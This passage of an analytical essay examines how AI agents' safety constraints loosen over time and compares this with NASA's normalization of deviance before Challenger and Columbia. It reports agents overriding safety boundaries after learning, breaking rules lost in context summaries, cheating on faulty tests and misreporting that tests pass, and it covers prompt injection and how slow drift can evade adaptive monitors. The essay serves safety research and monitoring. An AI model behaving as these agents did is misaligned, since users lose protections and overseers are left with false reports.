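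All these runs are short. An agent that handles 50 tasks a day would complete 800 in about two weeks, and nobody has published a comparable record of an agent that learned for a year. Many of the models are also old (GPT-4o was released in 2024), and newer ones may be better at ignoring unsuitable notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much safer than GPT-4o on BrowserART, but its rate rose by about the same proportion.

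Other language models assign most of the scores. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o graded every answer, including its own, although its grades agreed well with people's. If a grader is equally strict before and after the agent learns, its errors affect the scores themselves more than the difference between them. But learning can also change the style of the answers, which may affect how they are graded. For example, notes that teach an agent to write tidy numbered plans might make its half-hearted answers look more compliant, and the scores would then show erosion where there was none.

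### Did the learning cause the failures?

An agent behaves differently from one run to the next, so a failure after learning does not prove that the learning caused it. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared pairs of agents, one that could update itself and one that could not. Both acted as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The learning agent first worked through ordinary tasks, received feedback, and revised one part of itself: its standing instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills. Das and colleagues then switched off the learning and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely.

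The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their partners failed none. The partners' perfect record follows from the design, because an automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where the learning agent failed and its partner stayed safe. The result proves that such cases exist, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, but is weak evidence of how common they are.

A better estimate comes from all the tasks that the search tried. The learning agents failed 1,105 of these 3,435 tasks (32 per cent) and their partners failed 833 (24 per cent). In 514 cases only the learning agent failed, and in 242 only its partner did. The difference is far too large to be chance, so learning did make the agents less safe on these tasks. The 242 cases also show how much luck affects individual runs, so one safe run by the partner is weak evidence that learning caused any single failure. Because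 the search was designed to find tasks that the learning agent would fail, the gap for an ordinary user is probably smaller than 8 percentage points.

In the selected tests, the learning agents also completed more tasks than their partners, 47.2 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent. An operator who tracked only completed tasks would therefore have good reason to leave the learning on.

The agents failed 56 per cent of the selected tests when they revised their tools and skills, compared with 39 per cent for standing instructions and 37 per cent for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details from documents only if the caller asked for it, so later tasks exposed those details by default. Other agents wrote rules containing words like "always" or "all future", and those rules then took priority over a safety instruction at the top of the same file. Not all of the failures count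 as loosened constraints, because a quarter of the tests were for invented facts, which are a different kind of error.

The three models tested were fairly recent, and all were affected. Kimi K2.5 failed 61 per cent of the selected tests, Grok 4.3 failed 41 per cent and GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30 per cent. Kimi K2.5 was also used to judge every answer and rewrite the tasks, which may have influenced the ranking. Because each learning agent made several updates, the comparison cannot show which update caused the harm. Showing that would require comparing the learning agent with one that differed from it by a single note or tool.

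Das and colleagues also examined 480 of Kimi's written reasoning traces, which offer a clue to how the failures happen. The agent recognised a safety boundary and then overrode it in 39 per cent of the traces after learning, compared with 21 per cent without learning. A monitor that read the traces caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only about 55 per cent of the harmful outputs caused by tools, because an agent's reasoning can be harmless even when the tool it then calls does something unsafe.

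### Experience that makes agents safer

The main method in *SafeEvolve* uses experience to make agents more cautious. Mao and colleagues gave their agents harmless tasks, harmful requests, and harmless requests with malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file. A program scored each run. A stronger model then read the failures and proposed a change to either the safety instructions or a library of short written skills. The system tested both the old and new versions on the same tasks and kept the change only if the average score rose by at least a set amount and neither safety nor usefulness got worse.

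With the model's weights fixed, the improved library cut the first model's AgentHarm score from 56.5 to 16.8 and raised its refusals of harmful requests from 29 to 77 per cent. Training the model to use the library lowered the score further, to 12.3, and raised refusals to 84 per cent. Its score on harmless tasks also fell, from 83.1 to 71.3. Greater caution does not seem to require worse performance on harmless tasks, because the second model's refusals rose from 7 to 72 per cent while its score on harmless tasks rose from 43.6 to 63.4.

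These agents became safer because they encountered harmful requests and a program identified which responses were safe. SafeCoEvo, which halved unsafe outcomes in its tests, also relied on safety feedback. The agents in the study by Zhao and colleagues had only harmless tasks, where carrying on was always right, and they learned from their notes to carry on. Most deployed agents are probably closer to that situation, since few of their users make harmful requests and nobody labels the outcomes. Both of Mao and colleagues' models had only 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a stronger model would benefit.

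The acceptance rule compares each change with the version just before it, which is how bio-creep starts. But it is stricter than a non-inferiority test because it allows no measured loss of safety. Small losses could accumulate only if the test tasks failed to detect them.

### Rules that get lost on the way

An agent's constraint can also weaken during a single long task, before the agent has learned anything lasting. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* distinguishes five modes of *constraint drift*, in which a rule has less effect on agents' behaviour as they summarise their work, hand parts of it to each other and use tools. The paper's examples come from programming.

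| Mode | How the rule weakens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary omits or blurs it | "Do not delete outside the login module" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority | Permission widens when one agent delegates to another | An agent that may only read files edits the settings of a live system |
| Information flow | Sensitive content passes through an internal channel | A secret key ends up in a message between agents |
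| Accountability | The records do not show why an action was allowed | Nobody can establish whether a deletion was authorised |
| Utility-induced | The agent trades the rule against success at the task | The agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass |

The paper, which also proposes signed records for each rule, tests only part of this scheme. It re-examines 4,979 recorded runs in which groups of agents handled private data. Forbidden information appeared in 27 per cent of the final answers but in 69 per cent of the messages between agents. Filtering the final answers cut their rate to 3 per cent but left the rate in messages unchanged, so checking only the answers misses most leaks. The results do not show that the rule weakened during a run, and the paper does not test the memory, authority and utility-induced modes.

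*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence on memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent periodically replaces the older part of its history with a summary. This is a very simple online update, since the agent then follows the summary and no longer sees the original. In the paper's main example, a company tells its agent never to email anyone outside the company, and the agent refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. After the software replaces that history with a summary that records the state of the work but omits the rule, the agent sends the contract when asked again.

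Chen tested seven models on nine rules and checked the agents' actions directly rather than using a language model as judge. No agent broke a rule in 189 runs while the rule was visible. Agents broke it in 30 per cent of runs after one summary and in 47 per cent when nobody had stated it, so a single summary removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. Violation rates ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5.

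The missing rule explains these violations. Three other models checked 81 runs. None of the 18 runs where the summary kept the rule had violations, but 40 per cent of the other 63 did. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when Chen deleted it from a summary by hand, and never when Chen put it back. GLM-5.1 had done well before because it wrote better summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries of the company rules, it broke the rules in 53 per cent of runs.

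Summaries increased violations most for rules that a model could not have known in advance. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Training inclines models to follow the general norms whether or not the prompt states them. A developer who tested an agent only on general norms would conclude that summaries were nearly harmless.

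Chen deliberately made the summaries short. Agents broke the rule in 7 per cent of runs when summaries were limited to 300 words, and in 28 per cent when the limit was 15 words. Everyday summaries may therefore lose fewer rules than the main result suggests. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox and sets a condition. The summary leaves out the condition and turns the job into deleting promotional and spam emails.

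Where the rule is stored also matters. Many systems keep the developer's opening instructions, known as the system message, out of the summary. When Chen put company rules there, violations did not rise. They rose by 50 points when the same rules came from the user, by 45 when the rules were in the agent's memory, and by 33 when the rules came from a document the agent had opened.

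## What does normalization of deviance in human organisations show about learning machines?

Human organisations can also loosen a safety standard without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because nothing bad has followed. Her main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA kept detailed records of what engineers found after each flight and what managers then accepted, so researchers can trace how the standard changed.

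### From no damage to acceptable damage

The Shuttle's two booster rockets were built from steel segments, and each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch these rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to the rings.

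The first warning came from a ground pressure test in 1977, which showed that the joint opened slightly under load when it should have closed. The backup ring could then lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. Thiokol did not believe the test proved a serious problem, and the basic design stayed the same.

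In November 1981, the Shuttle returned from its second flight with 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres) of a primary O-ring burnt away. No later flight had worse damage to a primary O-ring between booster segments. NASA did not mention the damage at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

A year later, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a failure, so in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, NASA waived that requirement for this joint. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

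In February 1984, a flight damaged rings in two joints. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved the next flight on that basis. The limit on acceptable damage had moved from zero to 0.090 inches, about 5 per cent below the depth tested.

The January 1985 flight launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two of the joints between segments, and for the first time it heated a backup ring. Thiokol concluded that cold made this more likely, that the next flight might show the same behaviour, and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Its analysis filled 18 pages, but the top-level review received a single page that did not mention temperature.

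That June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from another booster and found a primary ring that had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the backup had lost 0.032. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. He said the leak test before launch had used too little pressure, so the putty that shielded the rings from heat had hidden a bad seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that the failure also cast doubt on the calculation for the other joints.

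The remedy was to test every nozzle joint at a higher pressure, although engineers knew that this blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle had already risen from 12 to 56 per cent when the test pressure went from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch. At 200 pounds it reached 88 per cent, so the pressure test, which was meant as a safety check, probably caused much of the growing damage.

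In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem, though nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, why he had done so, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, an entry in Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could stop the rings from sealing. Their executives and Marshall's managers rejected a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. The joints were at 31°F (−1°C) the next morning.

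That night, the managers had looked for a link between temperature and damage only among the flights with damage, where there was no clear pattern. Across all 24 flights, the joints between segments had shown damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300.

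### Why the decisions seemed reasonable

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. In *System Effects*, Vaughan asks why so many careful people saw nothing wrong with accepting these risks. In her view, the engineers and managers followed NASA's rules and believed that following them made each flight safe.

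She distinguishes three ways warnings lost their force. Some were mixed, because undamaged flights followed a damaged one and seemed to show that the problem was under control. After the first burnt ring in 1981, seven flights passed without known damage to the joints between segments, though the boosters from one sank. Other warnings were weak because they seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol described the cold before the January 1985 flight as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, but the next January was colder. Eventually the warnings became routine. Eight of the nine flights in 1985 showed burnt or heated rings, and by then damage looked like normal behaviour for the machine.

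Once NASA had flown with a damaged ring and nothing had happened, that decision became a precedent. Reversing it would have meant admitting that earlier flights had been unsafe. NASA also depended on Congress for money and needed to keep to its launch schedule. Vaughan calls the result a culture of production. The schedule mattered most when a problem was ambiguous, and she notes that NASA did stop flights for problems that looked plainly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct.

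Her third element is *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody intends it to. Senior managers relied on the project's own engineers for information. Each review passed its conclusions up to the next, and the cut from 18 pages to one shows how much could be lost along the way.

The Commission's evidence suggests that deviance had become normal mainly for the people with the authority to approve flights. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. A colleague, Robert Ebeling, told fellow engineers that the company should stop shipping motors until someone fixed the seals.

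### The same slope twice

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Shuttle's design did not allow for such strikes, but foam had come loose on earlier flights without causing a disaster. A few months before the accident, a large piece had hit a booster on another shuttle. Spaceflight Now reported that managers ordered engineers to look into a redesign but let flights continue because they regarded foam as a maintenance issue. In its documents for the next mission, NASA judged the tank "safe to fly with no new concerns and no added risk", according to CBS News' *Shuttle Foam Had History Of Problems*.

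After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, recorded all anomalies so that engineers could follow them over time, and created a central safety office. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that this office never got the direct authority over safety that the Commission had recommended. The Shuttle programme's budget also fell by 40 per cent in real terms over the decade before the Columbia accident. The Board concluded that by 2003 inadequate concern about unexpected behaviour, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had all returned.

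Vaughan adds that each safe return strengthened the belief that the Shuttle was a proven vehicle, which justified cutting safety staff. The Shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents, but by the rule of three, even that many safe flights in a row are compatible with a risk of up to 3.4 per cent per flight.

The similarity between the Challenger and Columbia accidents is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it seems. She worked on the staff of the Columbia inquiry, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two. The choice of what to compare therefore depends on her interpretation, although the history of the foam does not.

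### Pressure and practice

Vaughan describes a standard that officials revised step by step, while the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen began with the pressures on everyday work. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of this research, describes his 1997 model, in which an organisation operates within three boundaries. Beyond the first it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can do, and beyond the third it has accidents. People constantly try small changes in how they work. Managers favour changes that save money and workers favour changes that save effort, so work tends to move away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

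People see costs and workload every day, but they may discover the safety boundary only through an accident. In the warehouse, the manager wants more bins per hour and the staff are tired of freeing a blocked robot, so both would welcome a looser constraint.

Scott Snook, a former military engineer, studied *practical drift*, his term for practice separating from written rules. He examined a 1994 accident over northern Iraq in which two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopter pilots had made an operational error, equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had partly failed, and the air controllers and the different forces in the area had communicated poorly. Snook argued more broadly that repeating shortcuts that seem to work makes them legitimate.

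Rasmussen's migration is movement towards a real danger, whether or not a rule marks it. The warehouse robot migrates in this sense if it starts to make every pass at the highest permitted speed. Snook's practical drift is movement away from a rule, which need not increase the danger if the rule was a bad one. An agent that ignores a rule still in its prompt resembles Snook's case. In both kinds of movement, the official limit can stay where it was. The O-ring standard is the closest match to an eroded constraint, because NASA raised the limit itself, to 0.090 inches.

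Some safety researchers doubt that drift explains accidents. Sidney Dekker argues that safe operations may involve just as many departures from procedure as accidents do. If nine in ten crews skip a check that makes no difference, about nine in ten of the crews that crash will have skipped it. Erik Hollnagel goes further, arguing that drift usually leads to success because people gradually learn to handle conditions the rules do not cover. The physical evidence against the O-rings answers this objection for Challenger, but it doesn't show how often similar drift ends harmlessly.

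### People who approve an agent's actions

Watching people before anything goes wrong gives better evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command that could change something. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This alone does not show carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

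The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

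This fits the idea that uneventful approvals make people less careful, but there are other explanations. The testers may have been tired, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

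An earlier study of real use, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), supports a more favourable view of experienced users. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic took this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when something needs correcting, instead of checking every step.

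A less favourable reading is that people hand over more control and do little to compensate. The Decoder pointed out that interventions had not become much more frequent. Some of the increase is also to be expected, because users who no longer approve each step have to interrupt the agent instead of rejecting a step. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons listed, although an interruption listed as a correction might well have stopped a dangerous step.

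The less favourable reading seems better supported for routine approvals, where the planted commands were a direct test of whether people noticed danger. There is no such test for experienced users who supervise a running agent. People do not approve everything out of habit, though. They reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, perhaps because they get fewer plans and each one matters more to the result.

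Users' habits can also change the constraint itself. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without an approval request, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these users had rules so broad that the agent could run almost anything. A user who adds such a rule to avoid requests for harmless commands also removes the requests for dangerous ones.

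If a developer used the testers' decisions as labels to train a safety constraint, 86 per cent of the dangerous commands would enter the training data as safe. The system would learn to allow commands that testers had approved without paying attention, because the labels would not distinguish considered approvals from reflexive ones.

### Developers who get away with it

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to the companies that build agents. In a 2025 essay, quoted at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), he argues that developers increasingly let language model output trigger important actions, although they know it is unreliable. Because nothing bad usually happens, they reduce human oversight or drop it. His main concern is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file that it reads.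 He says companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

A clean record is even weaker evidence that a system is safe from attack than that it is safe from accidents, because an attacker may not try until the system is worth attacking, and can then repeat whatever works. Rehberger's essay offers an argument but no measurement of how many companies reason this way.

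Tests with deliberate attacks are a better basis for trust. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check switched on. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4 per cent. But they were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios, and if all repetitions of a scenario had the same outcome, the bound would be about 4 per cent. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who targeted the newer ones might succeed more often.

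### Agents that see a cheat accepted

Researchers can rerun software agents' decisions with one detail changed, which nobody can do with NASA's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

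In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. The figures below all come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent encountered | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
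| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Acceptance mattered, since the same cheat spread much further when the record labelled it as accepted. In this respect the automatic check resembled NASA's flight reviews, which turned a departure from the standard into a precedent. But acceptance cannot be the whole explanation, because a third of the agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. The record also showed them a method that worked on a problem they couldn't solve honestly.

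The instructions were partly responsible. One sentence told team agents that code was accepted when it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any other agent do it. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. For agents that received both this sentence and the ban on cheating, it may have been unclear which took priority.

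Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models differed widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Language models are therefore not bound to follow a teammate's example, although the tasks were all programming problems of one kind and might not reveal other weaknesses.

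### What carries over to machines

Part of NASA's error was statistical, and any learner that updates from outcomes could make it. By the rule of three, the 24 flights before Challenger's last launch are compatible with a risk of up to 12 per cent per flight, and the seven that came back with damaged joints between segments are compatible with a risk of up to 35 per cent for a flight with such damage. NASA misjudged the effect of temperature because it left out the undamaged flights, and software that trains only on incident reports would make the same mistake. NASA also judged new damage against damage it had already accepted, and this kind of comparison produces bio-creep whether a person or a machine makes it.

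Other parts of normalization of deviance come from pressures on people, such as having to defend a budget in Congress, answer to a manager who wants an old problem closed, or admit that earlier decisions were wrong before reversing them. A neural network doesn't face these pressures, but they still act on the people who choose its cost limit, read its test results and decide whether to release it. Structural secrecy partly carries over to machines. Software that summarises an agent's history can drop a rule, just as NASA's one-page chart dropped the temperature, but it does so because of a length limit rather than a hierarchy.

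NASA also had a graded warning that many learning systems lack, because the depth of a burn showed how close an O-ring had come to failing even on a safe flight. In a 1985 bench test by Thiokol, an O-ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. Engineers who understood this objected to the launch, but NASA explained the evidence away. A robot that learns only from whether its passes hurt anyone would have no such measurements and no engineers objecting, so its constraint could loosen for lack of evidence.

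Engineers can undo what a machine has learned, which gives machines an advantage over human organisations. At NASA, old practices returned despite new managers, new rules and a new safety office. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to that baseline. These agents had fixed weights, so restarting them removed nearly everything they had learned. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last if accepted cheats entered a permanent memory or the data for the next round of training.

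## How can a slow loosening be detected?

Engineers can restart or restore a machine only if they notice that it has changed. Accidents reveal a change slowly, because a clean record is likely even after a rare danger doubles. In a hospital example from *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, a group of seven patients has a 92 per cent chance of no adverse event at the normal rate and an 84 per cent chance when the odds double.

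Testing the constraint itself on known unsafe actions, called *probes* here, reveals loosening faster than waiting for accidents. The probes can come from a frozen reference set. The test harms nobody, and every wrong answer counts immediately, even if it has not led to an accident.

### Adding up small deviations

Hospitals and factories often watch for a change with the *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe a version for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an operation led to a serious complication:

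$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+W_t),\qquad W_t=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{after a bad outcome}\\[2mm] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *p*₀ is the normal rate of bad outcomes and *p*₁ is the higher rate that the user wants to detect. Bad outcomes raise the sum *S*, other outcomes lower it, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold *h*. The sum never goes below zero, so a long good run cannot offset a later bad one. Cordier and colleagues note that good runs can hide bad ones in a simpler chart that only adds up the difference between observed and expected complications.

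Once the rate has risen to *p*₁, the sum grows on average by

$$D=p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

per trial. This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new and old distributions, and the expected delay is roughly *h*/*D*. The table applies this to the warehouse robot, with a threshold of 5 and a doubling of the rate in both cases.

| | Accidents in use | False admissions on probes |
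|---|---|---|
| Normal rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Rate after doubling | 2 in 10,000 | 2% |
| Change in *S* after a bad outcome | +0.693 | +0.693 |
| Change in *S* otherwise | −0.0001 | −0.0102 |
| Average growth per trial after doubling | 0.0000386 | 0.00391 |
| Trials until the alarm | about 130,000 | about 1,300 |
| Bad outcomes by then | about 26 | about 26 |

The test needs about 26 bad outcomes, whether they are accidents on the warehouse floor or wrong answers on the probes.

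A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. At a threshold of 5, the probes would cause a false alarm about once in 60,000 trials. Doubling the threshold would make false alarms about 150 times rarer and double the delay. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) explains that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms if the trials are independent and both distributions are known.

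The delay can be much longer when a monitor has to infer whether an outcome was bad. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studied how quickly a monitor can detect that a language model has started to make things up. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens (short pieces of text). The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the change, but they caught it less than a third of the time. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Probes with known labels avoid most of this added delay.

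A CUSUM set to detect a doubling of the false-admission rate from 1 per cent tends to fall as long as the rate is below about 1.44 per cent, so a rise to 1.3 per cent could go unnoticed for a very long time. A more sensitive version, set to detect a rise to 1.25 per cent, would need about 17,000 probes. Engineers can run both at once to catch large changes quickly and small ones eventually.

An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a maternity unit where 27 babies in a year had a low Apgar score (a rating of a newborn's condition), ten more than expected. It recommends checking the data before looking for any other cause. Cordier and colleagues adjust the weights for each patient's risk, so surgeons don't trigger alarms by taking on harder cases. The warehouse would need a similar adjustment if it moved the robot to a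 busier aisle.

### What repeated tests on the same cases can show

The figure of 1,300 probes assumes that each probe is drawn independently from the same population of unsafe actions. A frozen reference set of 400 cases cannot supply 1,300 such draws. If the constraint always gives the same answer to the same case, running the set again adds no information.

Suppose the true false-admission rate is 1 per cent, but the set happens to contain 8 cases that the constraint wrongly permits, instead of the expected 4. The chance of 8 or more is about 5 per cent. If an engineer reruns the same set every night and feeds the results into a CUSUM, the sum will rise by about 1.6 each time and trigger an alarm by the fourth night, although nothing has changed. The opposite mistake, missing a real loosening, is worse. If the set contains only 2 wrongly permitted cases at first and the number doubles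 to 4, the sum will never reach the threshold, however often the engineer repeats the test.

One solution is to draw 100 new probes each night from a pool of 10,000 labelled cases. The doubling would then take about 13 nights to detect, and the pool would last 100 nights. Another solution is to keep the fixed set but count how many verdicts changed in each direction. Suppose an update makes the constraint permit 10 cases that it used to block, and block one that it used to permit. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided towards permission would occur only 0.6 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation treats the changed cases as independent, so ten near-copies of one blind-corner case should count as little more than one.

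Results from actual use are rarely independent. One wet floor can cause several near misses in an hour. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the same problem in language models, where users adapt their requests to earlier answers, and tools and stored documents feed results back into later answers. When results are dependent, a threshold calculated for independent trials can give many more false alarms than planned.

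### A fixed anchor and a moving one

A monitor also needs a fixed early version to compare the current one with, as approval tests do, because comparing only with the previous version can miss a series of small losses. Comparison with the previous version is still useful because it shows which update caused a loss and can reveal when recent improvements have been lost.

Choosing a baseline is harder for systems that learn. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor for agents that learn from a changing environment needs an adaptive baseline, since a fixed one would raise alarms about legitimate learning. But an adversary that changes its behaviour slowly enough can escape an adaptive baseline, and erosion can be just as slow without an adversary. The paper concludes that such systems need more than one chart.

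A moving baseline can hide even a sudden change. Some monitors rank each new observation among all those seen so far. After a shift, observations of the new kind gradually fill this baseline and start to look normal. To prevent this, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) compares every observation with a fixed reference sample.

### How a reference set loses its value

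The labels in a frozen test set can become outdated when conditions change, as with the smoother warehouse floor. Engineers then need copies of the old versions of the constraint to rescore them with the new labels.

The frozen test cases can also leak into training. Testing can itself cause a leak if the agent has a memory, because the agent may write notes about the test requests and consult them next time. Testing a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy prevents this. A separate set of fresh cases of the same kind can reveal a leak that has already happened. If the constraint permits 8 of 400 frozen cases but 24 of 400 fresh ones, it has probably learned the frozen cases rather than the danger they represent.

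Finally, a test set covers only dangers that somebody thought of. A test set about emails and calendars does not cover an agent that has just written itself a tool for making payments. Engineers can add new cases if they keep the scores on the old cases separate.

As with repeated approval tests, a test set also loses value when developers use it to choose between versions. Gasser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that replacing a worn-out benchmark helps, but treats the problem as a fault of that benchmark when it is a general effect of optimising against any measure. A regular supply of unseen cases seems better than a single replacement set, though labelling them costs money.

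### Checking every night without fooling oneself

Ordinary tests repeated every night will eventually give a false alarm, just as repeated approval tests will eventually let a bad update through. *WATCH* (2025) notes that classical methods often required a stopping time fixed in advance. That doesn't suit a system that may run for years. Newer methods remain valid no matter how often engineers check the results or when they decide to stop.

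A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each moment, that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability. A monitor can calculate a lower bound on the system's error rate in use and an upper bound on its error rate before release. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than an agreed tolerance.

A *test martingale* expresses the same idea as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the false-admission rate has risen above 1 per cent. Each false admission doubles the money, and each correct block multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the rate is still exactly 1 per cent, the bet is fair, because 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units and setting off a false alarm there. CUSUM has a weaker guarantee, since it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

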